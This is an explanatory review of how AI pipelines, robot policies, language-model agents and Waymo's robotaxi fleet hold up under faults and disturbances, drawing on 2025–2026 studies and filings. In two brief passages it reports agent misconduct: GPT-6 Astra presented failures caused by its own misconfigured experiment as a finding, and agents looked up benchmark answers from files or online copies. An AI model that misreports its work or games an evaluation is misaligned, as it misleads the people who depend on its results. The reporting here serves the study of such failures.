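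Paul and Nandy sorted the incidents by where they began: 38 in retrieval, 31 in generation by the language model, 29 in tools, 28 in the software that coordinates the steps, and 24 in mismatches between the formats of different parts. In one mismatch, a threshold changed very slightly as it passed between two programming languages. Because a later step required an exact match, 23% of results silently disappeared.

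In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing output that passed its health checks but was wrong. People took 4.2 days on average to notice these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. The true delay may be longer, because the study included only incidents with a documented cause, which leaves out any failure that nobody has noticed yet. The study also covered only systems with at least two interacting AI components, so it cannot show how common interaction failures are compared with plain model errors. Some of the 31 generation incidents were model errors that bad documents made more likely.

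### Testing the safeguards

Paul and Nandy built a six-component system to test possible remedies through fault injection, which means deliberately causing faults in a running system to see how it responds. They wrote 23 faults, one for each type of failure in their list, such as secretly replacing the model that encodes documents or slowing down a tool. They ran each fault 100 times with each safeguard and 100 times without it.

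| Safeguard | How it works | Result in the test system |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Stops calling a part after repeated errors and uses a substitute response | A fault reached 0.4 further components on average, down from 3.8 |
| Quality gate | Checks the content passing between parts, such as whether documents match the question | Caught 73% of silent failures |
| Separate resources | Gives each part its own memory and request limits | A fault affected 28% of simultaneous requests, down from 78% |
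| Meaning check | Tests whether an output makes sense, as well as whether its format is right | Caught 81% of errors that had passed format checks |
| Strict formats | Rejects data that does not match an agreed type | Prevented 92% of format mismatches |

Systems with at least three of these safeguards took 8.4 minutes on average to recover from a fault, compared with 28.7 minutes for systems with only basic monitoring. The researchers acknowledge that they did not compare their safeguards with the common practice of making software retry a failed request after a pause, so the gain over an ordinary well-run system is probably smaller.

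The results also come from one test system, and the company incidents came from a small number of organisations. The researchers derived both the faults and the safeguards from the same list of failures, so the test measures how well each safeguard handles problems its designers anticipated. Safeguards can make unanticipated problems worse, as in Sentry's outage, where a circuit breaker used as a fallback rule worsened the failure. The quality gates add about 120 milliseconds to each request, which may be too slow for some products.

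These figures show that checks at the connections between parts caught most of the faults that checks on single parts had missed, without anyone having to test the complete product in use.

### Groups of agents

Some developers now give copies of a language model, called agents, different roles such as planner, programmer and reviewer, and let them exchange messages. Paul and Nandy summarise the largest early study of how such groups fail, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025). The study examined more than 1,600 records of runs from seven software frameworks and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of the finished task. People who classified the same records agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

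The last two groups of failures do not arise in a test of one model answering one question, because the model has no other agent to misunderstand. But a list of failure types does not show whether a better model would have avoided them. A stronger reviewer model might catch mistakes that a weaker one misses in the same system.

Paul and Nandy also describe experiments by Xie and colleagues (2026), in which a single error planted in a group of agents led to widespread failure. Adding a layer that traces where each claim came from raised the rate of successful defence from 0.32 to 0.89. In another study they summarise, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that choosing the best model for each step separately did not produce the best system.

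A whole system can score low even if its parts do not interact badly. If a task takes ten independent steps that each succeed 95% of the time, and one error ruins the result, the system will succeed only about 60% of the time. To find an interaction, researchers have to predict the system's score from the scores of its parts and compare that prediction with its actual score.

### Disturbances that do little harm alone

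A robot policy is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests 17 policies on simulated household tasks, such as putting a book into a desk organiser, with 42 kinds of change to the objects, cameras, lighting, controls or wording. It also tests five of the policies with two or three changes at once, which allows a comparison between the effects of single changes and of combinations.

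One change makes the object a tight fit for its container, and another gives an object a new colour. The table compares each policy's success rate under each change with two predictions of its success rate under both at once. The first prediction is the product of the two success rates, which assumes that failures are independent. The second is a minimum, calculated by adding the failures. If the tight fit alone causes 30 failures in 100 runs and the colour alone causes 6, the two together should cause at most 36, so at least 64 runs should succeed, unless the combination causes failures of its own.

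| Policy | Tight fit alone | New colour alone | Expected if independent | Minimum without new failures | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.6% | 94.2% | 65.6% | 63.8% | 12.5% |
| π0.5 | 70.0% | 92.5% | 64.8% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Anchor-Align | 72.5% | 86.7% | 62.9% | 59.2% | 10.0% |
| FastWAM | 80.3% | 91.2% | 73.2% | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| Cosmos Policy | 87.5% | 99.2% | 86.8% | 86.7% | 12.9% |

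The results are similar when the tight fit is combined with a timing error between the arm and its gripper, or with that error and a new table texture. Each change alone left success between 69.6% and 99.2%. Combined with the tight fit, they left it between 9.2% and 12.9%, whereas independent failures would give 45% to 87%. Even if the failures never overlapped, success would be higher than the observed rates, so the combinations seem to produce new failures.

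This result calls for caution, though, because the benchmark has eight test tasks and 12.5% is exactly one in eight. Five policies with quite different designs all ended up close to that figure, which could mean that the combined scene leaves one task feasible and makes the other seven nearly impossible. Each single change went through six rounds of human review, but the paper describes no such review of the combinations.

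The five policies succeeded in 15% to 21% of runs when an object blocked the place where the robot had to put something down, but in 60% to 81% when the simulator also knocked the arm out of position. A second disturbance should not normally help that much, so the simulator may have applied the first one differently in the two tests.

Not every combination was harmful. All five policies still succeeded at least 75% of the time when an object's colour, the table's texture and the lighting changed together. For π0.5, a stronger policy, combining a dropped object with a reworded instruction was much worse than either change alone. It succeeded in 65.3% of runs with the dropped object, 94.2% with the new wording and only 17.5% with both. If the failures were independent, it would have succeeded in 61.5%. This drop does not correspond to one task in eight, but the averages again don't show which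 runs changed.

### Following the same start through every condition

Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, tracked individual runs. They tested six robot policies from 400 starting positions, ten for each of 40 tasks. From each position, they ran each policy under six changes separately: camera position, lighting, the arm's starting pose, image noise, errors in the arm's movement, and a reworded instruction. They then ran it once more from the same position with all six changes together. They did this at three levels of severity.

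Averages hide whether different changes cause failures on the same starts. Suppose that a camera change and a lighting change each spoil 25 starts out of 100. If they spoil the same 25, then 75 starts survive both tests. If they spoil different ones, only 50 do. Multiplying the averages predicts about 56 in either case. The researchers call the predicted rate S_indep, the share of starts that survive every change separately S_conj, and the success rate with all the changes together S_sim. The gap between the prediction and the result then splits into two parts:

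S_sim − S_indep = (S_conj − S_indep) + (S_sim − S_conj).

The first bracket measures overlap, meaning how far the changes cause failures on the same starts, and needs no combined test. The second measures what happens only when the changes occur together. It can be close to zero because the outcomes hardly change, or because the new failures are offset by starts that failed under some single change but succeeded under all six.

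Changes from failure to success were common. At medium severity, OpenVLA-OFT had 55 of them and 54 new failures among its 400 starts, so its average success rate changed by only a quarter of a percentage point even though the outcome changed for more than a quarter of the starts. The largest share of changed outcomes was 34.5%, for the policy VLA-JEPA at medium severity.

The results for VLA-JEPA at the mildest severity allow a direct answer to the question of whether the single tests predict the combined one. The researchers' percentages work out to these counts:

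| Result under the six changes separately | Succeeded with all six together | Failed with all six together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded every time | 313 | 39 | 352 |
| Failed at least once | 35 | 13 | 48 |
| Total | 348 | 52 | 400 |

The single tests gave a useful warning. Starts that had passed them all failed the combined test 11% of the time, compared with 27% for starts that had failed at least one. But 39 of the 52 combined failures came from starts that had passed all the single tests, because those starts made up 88% of the total.

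Part of this disagreement may be luck. A policy that failed 5% of its runs at random, regardless of any disturbance, would get through six separate runs about 74% of the time. About 4% of starts would then count as new failures and 25% as rescues, even though the changes had no effect. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the whole test for the three policies that choose movements partly at random, and the two rates moved by less than 3 percentage points. The rates are therefore stable, but they would also be stable for a policy that failed at random.

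Luck of this simple kind cannot be the whole explanation, because it would always produce at least six rescues for each new failure. VLA-JEPA had 39 new failures and 35 rescues at the mildest severity, and 91 new failures and 47 rescues at medium severity. The result for OpenVLA-OFT is also harder to attribute to luck, since that policy does not choose its movements at random.

All these experiments used one kind of robot arm in simulation. They also combined all six changes at once, so the results don't show which pair caused a given failure. Testing every pair would take much longer. The 42 changes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* form 861 pairs and 11,480 groups of three, and the benchmark tests ten of each.

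## Does a more capable model make a more robust system?

Nobody can test a system under every combination of disturbances, so it would help developers if models that did a task better also coped better with change. Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether they do. Researchers at IBM and elsewhere concluded that robustness emerges once a model masters a task, while a group at Princeton found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years of increasingly accurate models.

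### Consistent answers on mastered tasks

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, tested nine language models with openly published weights on six sets of questions. The easiest set asks whether a film review is positive, and the hardest contains graduate-level problems. They asked each model 100 questions from each set, each in 24 ways. The 24 ways combined two wordings, two or four worked examples in the prompt, two levels of randomness in the model's choice of words, and three noise conditions (none, odd characters in place of spaces, or random text at both ends).

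A model counted as robust on a question if it gave the same answer all 24 times, whether or not the answer was right. Plotted against accuracy, the share of robust answers fell close to a line with a slope of 1.05, so an extra 10 points of accuracy went with about 10.5 extra points of robustness. Accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variation in robustness.

High accuracy does not guarantee this result. A model that answers 97% of the film-review prompts correctly gets 72 of the 2,400 wrong. If all 72 errors fall on three questions that it always gets wrong, it is robust on all 100 questions. If each error falls on a different question, it is robust on only 28. If every prompt carries the same independent 3% risk of error, the model answers about 0.97²⁴, or 48%, of the questions correctly every time. The nine models were 95% to 97% accurate on the film reviews. Their errors were concentrated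 on a few questions, so they were robust on 81% to 94% of them, compared with the 33% to 54% that independent errors would have given.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness depends mainly on competence at a particular task and only weakly on the model. They suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness. They also suggest that models are already dependable on many older tasks that researchers have abandoned as too easy.

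Their results include a clear exception. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but the larger model was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on 56%. Much of the line's good fit comes from comparing easy tasks with hard ones, since average accuracy on the six sets ranged from 45% to 97%. The line is a weaker guide to choosing between two models for the same task.

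Consistent failure can also look like robustness. The researchers reanalysed ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, and found a correlation of 0.91 between performance and robustness. ToRR defines robustness by how little a model's score on a question varies. But on its financial questions, the model with the highest robustness (0.63) had the lowest accuracy (4%). It failed nearly every question, so rewording rarely changed its score.

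### How the Princeton study tested agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model as an agent that could use tools and take many steps to finish a task. They tested the agents on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks that require browsing the web, reading files or running code to find an answer, and on τ-bench, where the agent works in customer service for an airline and changes bookings in a database. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

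The tests went as follows:

- They ran each task five times, with randomness set to zero where the model allowed it.
- GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways, adding typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments but keeping the meaning.
- They injected faults, such as timeouts and server errors, with a probability of 0.2 for each call to a tool.
- They altered the format of tools and data, so that a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM and a field called flight_number became flightNumber.
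- They asked the agent to rate its confidence in its own result from 0 to 100.

They measure how far an agent repeats its results with a score called outcome consistency:

C = (1/T) Σ (2p(t) − 1)².

Here T is the number of tasks, p(t) is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at task t, and the sum covers all the tasks. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

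Suppose two agents each have an accuracy of 90%. One succeeds on 90% of runs of every task, so each task contributes (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 and the agent's consistency is 0.64. The other always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, so its consistency is 1. A company that uses the consistent agent can find out which tasks it fails and send those to a person, but the inconsistent agent might fail on any task.

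Inconsistent agents have one advantage that the score doesn't measure. If the runs are independent, taking the majority answer of three runs raises the inconsistent agent's accuracy from 90% to 97.2% but doesn't change the consistent agent's accuracy. This works for looking up a fact but not for issuing a refund.

Scoring agents on five runs also makes them look slightly steadier than they are. An agent with a true success rate of 90% on every task would score 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, and one with a 50% rate would score 0.2 instead of 0.

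For each kind of disturbance, the researchers calculate a robustness ratio:

R = min(A₁/A₀, 1).

A₀ is the agent's accuracy in normal conditions, and A₁ is its accuracy under the disturbance. An agent that falls from 80% to 72% when someone rewords the instructions scores 72/80, or 0.9. Like the robot policies' average success rates, this ratio can stay the same while many individual results change.

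### What improved and what did not

The results for faults and altered formats favour the view that robustness comes with ability, because most models scored close to 1. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, shows that 12 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy under faults, and 13 kept at least 90% when formats changed.

However, the least accurate agent, which succeeded only 16.7% of the time, also lost no accuracy under faults. The test may have been too easy. According to the published code outline, the testing program itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the faults remain after these retries, affecting about 2.1% of all calls. An agent that makes 20 calls would encounter no faults in about 65% of its runs.

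Agents had more trouble with reworded instructions. On the dashboard, the ratios for rewording ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, and the agent with the highest ratio had an accuracy of only 50.3%. Most leading models handled rewording well in τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy in GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline task allows few valid actions, which limits the damage from a misreading. In an open-ended web search, a slight misreading can lead to many wrong steps.

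Consistency improved little. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, and outcome consistency on the dashboard ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of actions on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

Recent models are better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. But on GAIA they have not become noticeably better at giving higher confidence to the tasks they get right than to those they get wrong, and some of the newest are worse at it. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, with 80.0% accuracy, scored 0.54 on this measure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

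This weakness matters for any system that asks a person for help when it is unsure. Suppose an agent fails 20 tasks out of 100, and a person checks the 20 it is least sure of. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it failed, the person will catch about four of the failures and miss about 16.

Recent models also broke fewer of the airline's rules, although wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation. GPT-4o judged whether an agent had broken a rule, and the researchers acknowledge that this method has reliability problems. They leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare but severe failure.

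The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and a measure of how well confidence matches results. It rose moderately over the two years on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. But more accurate agents on the dashboard are generally more reliable. Accuracy accounts for about 84% of the variation in reliability among the 15 agents, not far below the 92.4% that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found. The fitted line is much flatter than theirs, though, and an agent that is ten points more accurate is on average only 0.026 more reliable on a scale from 0 to 1.

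Even that small gain is partly accuracy counted a second time. The most and least reliable agents differ by 0.18, and about 0.14 of that comes from the confidence measure, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and result. An agent that claimed 90% confidence on every task would score 0.33 if it were right 17% of the time and 0.83 if it were right 80% of the time, though it would be no better at recognising its own failures. This supports the Princeton group's conclusion that accuracy has improved much faster than the other qualities.

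### Why the two studies disagree

The studies use "robustness" to mean different things. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues call a model robust if it gives the same answer to a question however someone presents it. Rabanser and colleagues call an agent robust if its average accuracy holds up under a disturbance, and they treat robustness as one of four parts of reliability. Their main finding depends heavily on the other parts, especially run-to-run consistency and confidence.

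The tasks also differ. Classifying a film review takes one word, and the models classify nearly all the reviews correctly. A GAIA task can take dozens of steps, and a small difference in an early step can change everything that follows. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not extend to tool use or to closed models such as those in the Princeton study.

The two sets of results are therefore largely compatible. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found low robustness on questions that models often get wrong, so they too would expect an agent with 75% accuracy to be unsteady. The remaining disagreement is whether developers need to work on reliability separately or can wait for it to improve as accuracy rises.

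The two studies also hold different things fixed. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared easy tasks with hard ones, using the same models throughout. Rabanser and colleagues compared older models with newer ones on the same tasks, using the same scaffold within each benchmark. A scaffold, or harness, is the program that gives a model its tools and returns the results to it.

The choice of scaffold can matter as much as the choice of model. Fortune (2026) reports that when the Arc Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, the model scored 99.9% with a particularly powerful harness and 63% with the standard one. Princeton University's agent leaderboard, *HAL*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench after the researchers switched to a scaffold that uses Claude Code, though part of the gain came from correcting grading errors.

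Faults in a scaffold can also distort measures of consistency. The Princeton researchers found that their GAIA scaffold lacked a piece of software, which made agents fail every task involving a certain type of spreadsheet. An agent that always fails such tasks counts as perfectly consistent on them. The researchers also found that agents could look up the answers, either in a file they could access or on websites with copies of the benchmark. They fixed these problems before publishing the final results, but they tested only one scaffold per benchmark and note that others might produce quite different reliability scores.

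### Whether capability will close the gap

Rabanser and colleagues consider the objection that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable, so nobody needs to measure reliability separately. A model that always succeeds is consistent by definition, and its confidence estimates are accurate if they are always 100%.

They accept this for perfect accuracy but argue that it matters little in practice, because current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Below perfect accuracy, two equally accurate models can behave very differently, like the two agents with 90% accuracy.

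A model has to be close to perfect before its accuracy alone guarantees consistent outcomes. By the consistency formula, an agent with average accuracy a has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². At 80% accuracy this minimum is only 0.36, so outcomes can still vary a lot between runs, but it rises to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. These minimums apply only to repeated runs in the same conditions, so even an agent with 99% accuracy may do badly when its instructions or tools change.

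The reply is also more convincing for people who respond to a better agent by giving it harder work. A company that uses an agent to sort invoices has much the same task from year to year, so better models may well close the gap there.

AI models are improving quickly at open-ended work but still have much room to improve. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture and video. The highest share of projects that any agent completed to a professional standard rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in under eight months. Gemini 3 Pro completed only 1.25%, less than much older systems, so newer models were not always better.

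A better model can also make a system less dependable if it leads people to remove a safeguard. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite their unreliability because programmers review the code. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time and a reviewer catches 80% of its mistakes, so two results in 100 are wrong. Switching to an agent that is right 95% of the time and dropping the reviewer raises that to five in 100.

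### The models of late 2026

As of late November 2026, the Princeton group's dashboard had reliability scores only for models up to the middle of the year. Among these, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

One published figure measures a newer model's consistency from run to run. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's result on AA-AnalystAgent, a test that involves finding figures in real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

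This figure alone does not show how consistent the model is. If the model failed all five attempts at each of the remaining questions, its average accuracy was 62.5% and its outcome consistency was 1. If it succeeded on four of the five attempts at each, its accuracy was 92.5% and its consistency was 0.76. A company that wanted to use the model would need to know which case is closer to the truth, because questions the model always gets wrong need a different fix from questions it sometimes gets wrong.

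The research group Epoch AI has compared models' benchmark scores with their performance on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. For each task, employees listed what they would expect of a colleague and graded the models by the share of these requirements they met. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%. The two models were also close on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, with scores of 164 and 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

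Their successors were also roughly level on the index, but not on Epoch's tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. None of the six models in the study met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. An organisation choosing between the two leading models by index score would have had no reason to expect such a gap.

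That doesn't make Fable 5.2 the better choice for all work. IBTimes UK reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra led Fable by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional tasks. The comparison covered 122 tasks for Astra and 113 for Fable. The ranking evidently depends on the work and on who sets the standard.

Epoch's study is also only indirect evidence about robustness, because it measured the quality of the models' work, not how they respond to disturbances. But some of the mistakes matter for robustness. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An agent that mistakes a fault in its own setup for a result is unlikely to ask for help.

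Epoch's work also provides some evidence for Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' view. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models have mastered leaves the harder ones in the average, so the scores understate how much routine work the models can already do.

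## Can real operating conditions be foreseen and tested in advance?

A company whose AI system refers uncertain cases to people has to decide how many people to employ before it knows how many cases there will be. A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested the decision made by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. The event is well documented because the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for the service, asked the company and the city what had happened.

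### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. According to Waymo's filing (2026), a car may also request confirmation from remote staff that it can safely cross, and then waits for an answer.

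This worked for several hours. Waymo detected dark signals from about noon but saw no notable problems until about 5 p.m., when requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Answers took longer, and some cars waited at dark intersections. At about 5.55 p.m. the company stopped offering rides and sped up its efforts to park its cars or bring them back. It had already started bringing some back at about 3 p.m. because its depots had lost power.

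City records in the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) date the first trouble earlier. Firefighters who reached the substation at 2.20 p.m. had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic. An ambulance sent out at 5.14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5.32 p.m. the fire department sent crews to a fire near Grant Avenue, where another Waymo blocked one of the units. A dispatcher called Waymo's emergency line at 5.43 p.m. to have it moved and was still on hold ten minutes later.

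Between 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to that line. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it spent on hold, and one person stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The dispatchers also handled 3,978 emergency calls that day, compared with an average of 2,785.

The mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually bypassed the emergency line and texted Waymo's co-chief executive. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) describes five messages he sent her over three hours, starting at 5.46 p.m. with one about a car blocking a fire engine. At 8.24 p.m. she replied that all the places he had listed were clear.

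### What the figures count

Waymo reported that 829 of its vehicles had operated in the area affected by the blackout at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Three days after the blackout, the company wrote in its blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals.

The filing also gives 1,593 "stoppage events". The commission defines these as stops of at least 120 seconds in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objects that nobody can tell whether help was necessary without reviewing each stop, and that the total includes ordinary delays, such as waiting behind a stationary car. In over 96% of cases the car later drove on by itself. Staff or emergency workers had to collect the rest, at most 64, and some of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic.

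The total counts stops, not cars. After a city hearing in March 2026, the county transportation authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Only 829 had been in the area, and they averaged just under two stops each. If every stop had happened at a dark signal, and no car had stopped twice at the same one, about 23% of the 7,000 crossings would have involved a wait of two minutes or more. The true share must be lower because some stops had other causes.

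So the driving software seems to have coped with most dark traffic signals. But a two-minute stop and a 40-minute stop count the same, and Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted or where they happened. At the hearing, its representatives also declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars.

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them a Waymo blocked a bus or tram, in one case delaying it by 41 minutes. The city thinks its count is far too low, because its staff put their normal duties ahead of paperwork, and it concedes that it cannot fully separate the effect of the cars from the effect of the power cut. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved by hand, while the city found at least four incidents in which they had done so.

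Most of the reports to the city came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had stopped offering rides.

### How the backlog grew

Remote staff are a common fallback for driverless vehicles, but companies differ in what a vehicle does when nobody answers. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that an Aurora driverless lorry would carry out a safe manoeuvre if nobody answered, such as pulling off the freeway. In San Francisco, a Waymo waiting for confirmation stayed at the intersection.

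Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They only respond to requests and do not watch the cars. Waymo told Markey that getting an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The company has not published how many requests arrived during the blackout or how long each took to handle, so every number in the example below is an assumption.

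Let N be the number of cars and T the time in minutes between one car's requests while it is moving. Let s be the number of staff and h the minutes each request takes. The cars send N/T requests a minute and the staff can answer s/h. A backlog forms when

N/T > s/h.

If ten staff handle requests from 600 cars and each request takes half a minute on average, they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary day each car sends one request an hour, so the staff receive ten a minute and are busy half the time. If requests arrive at random and handling times vary randomly around the average, a standard queueing formula gives a 4% chance that a request has to wait, with an average wait of about six seconds for those that do.

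Now a blackout makes each moving car send a request every 20 minutes. Thirty requests arrive each minute and the staff answer 20, so at first the backlog grows by ten cars a minute. It does not grow for ever, because a car that is waiting can't reach another dark signal. It levels off when the cars still moving send only 20 requests a minute, which happens when 400 are moving and 200 are standing. In general, the number standing is

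W = N − T × s/h.

Standing cars then make the staff's work harder, because finding a way round them takes longer than confirming that a junction is clear. If each answer takes a minute instead of half a minute, the number of standing cars doubles. The table gives these cases and three possible remedies.

| Situation (all numbers assumed) | Requests a minute with every car moving | Answers a minute | Cars standing | Time to get an answer |
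|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 10 | 20 | About 5 | About half a minute |
| Blackout | 30 | 20 | 200 | 10 minutes |
| Blackout, answers take twice as long | 30 | 10 | 400 | 40 minutes |
| Blackout, twice as many staff | 30 | 40 | Fewer than 20 | Under a minute |
| Blackout, cars send half as many requests | 15 | 20 | Fewer than 20 | Under a minute |
| Blackout, half the cars off the road | 15 | 20 | Fewer than 20 | Under a minute |

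On an ordinary day, about 100 requests arrive in ten minutes and the staff can answer 200, so the staffing would have looked generous. If the cars send requests independently, the total has a standard deviation of about 10, and chance alone would practically never overload the staff. During the blackout, 300 requests arrive in ten minutes because one cause affects every car. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a reserve that is ample for independent events may not protect against it.

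The example also fits Waymo's explanation that it introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. With 100 cars, the same blackout produces five requests a minute, which ten staff answer without delay. A company with only that experience would have no warning that the same rule fails at 600 cars.

Better driving software could make the problem worse. In its reply to Markey, Waymo wrote that its cars need help less and less often per mile, and that staffing levels will change accordingly. Suppose the 600 cars improve until each sends one request every two hours on an ordinary day, and the company halves its staff to five. Ordinary service stays about as good as before. But if a blackout still makes each moving car send a request every 20 minutes, 400 cars end up stopped instead of 200. This would not happen if the improvement also reduced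 requests at dark signals, or if the company kept staff in reserve.

### Four explanations

Waymo blamed an unusual event and a cautious rule that no longer suited the size of its fleet. It now tells its cars which areas have lost power so that they request fewer confirmations before crossing dark signals there, and a sudden rise in such requests triggers an alert. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, similarly argued in the *Mass Transit* article that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been able to proceed without a person's confirmation.

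Waymo's general record gives the company some grounds for trusting its software at a dark junction. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That works out to about three crashes instead of about 58.

But the record could not have shown the problem. It includes only crashes in which a Waymo hit something or was hit, so an ambulance that arrives 40 minutes late does not appear in it. It is also an average over every mile. If each of the 829 cars drove 100 miles on the day of the blackout, which is a guess, that day would make up 0.03% of the total miles. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance.

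Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at once, and thought it should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. The filings support his view on the timing, since nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the end of rides, and the company had known for two hours before the surge that its own depots had no power. Even after rides end, cars returning to a depot still have to cross dark junctions, which probably helps explain why so many reports came after 6 p.m.

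Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and used to advise the federal road safety regulator, wanted the government to regulate remote operations and make companies provide backup staff for catastrophic failures. In the Reuters report carried by the Cyprus Mail, she and Koopman both called for additional permits once a fleet passes a certain size. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Markey later asked the regulator to investigate the industry's use of remote staff. Extra staff help only if their advice is sound. The companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office cites an inquiry by federal crash investigators into a Waymo incident, and that inquiry casts doubt on the companies' claim.

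In the example, any one of these three remedies, shown in the last three rows of the table, prevents the backlog. Reducing confirmations at dark signals costs little, but it gives up a human check and does nothing about a flood. Reserve staff could help with many kinds of trouble but would be idle most days. Taking cars off the road early enough works whatever the cause.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith speculated about a fourth explanation. Images from that evening showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Freeing them may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if the company's software treats each car as an independent unit. For example, if five cars are waiting in one lane and staff answer them in random order, they will on average answer two of the cars behind before they reach the front one, and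 those two cannot move until it does. Smith thought that poor sorting of requests could cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a system for ranking problems by urgency, which suggests that he was at least partly right.

Smith also objected to how the industry defines a safe stop. A driverless car that cannot continue should reach a "minimal risk condition", and he has argued for years that the term needs a minimum standard. A car stopped in a live traffic lane may have little risk of a crash, but it can still delay an ambulance.

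### Whether the lesson carried over

Waymo applied one lesson within days. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports that the company paused its service there on 25 December 2025 because of a flash flood warning.

After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic around the Presidio, a large park near the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power and had to wait for tow trucks (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Clearing them took several hours (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026). This was a harder test because the trouble did not involve dark signals.

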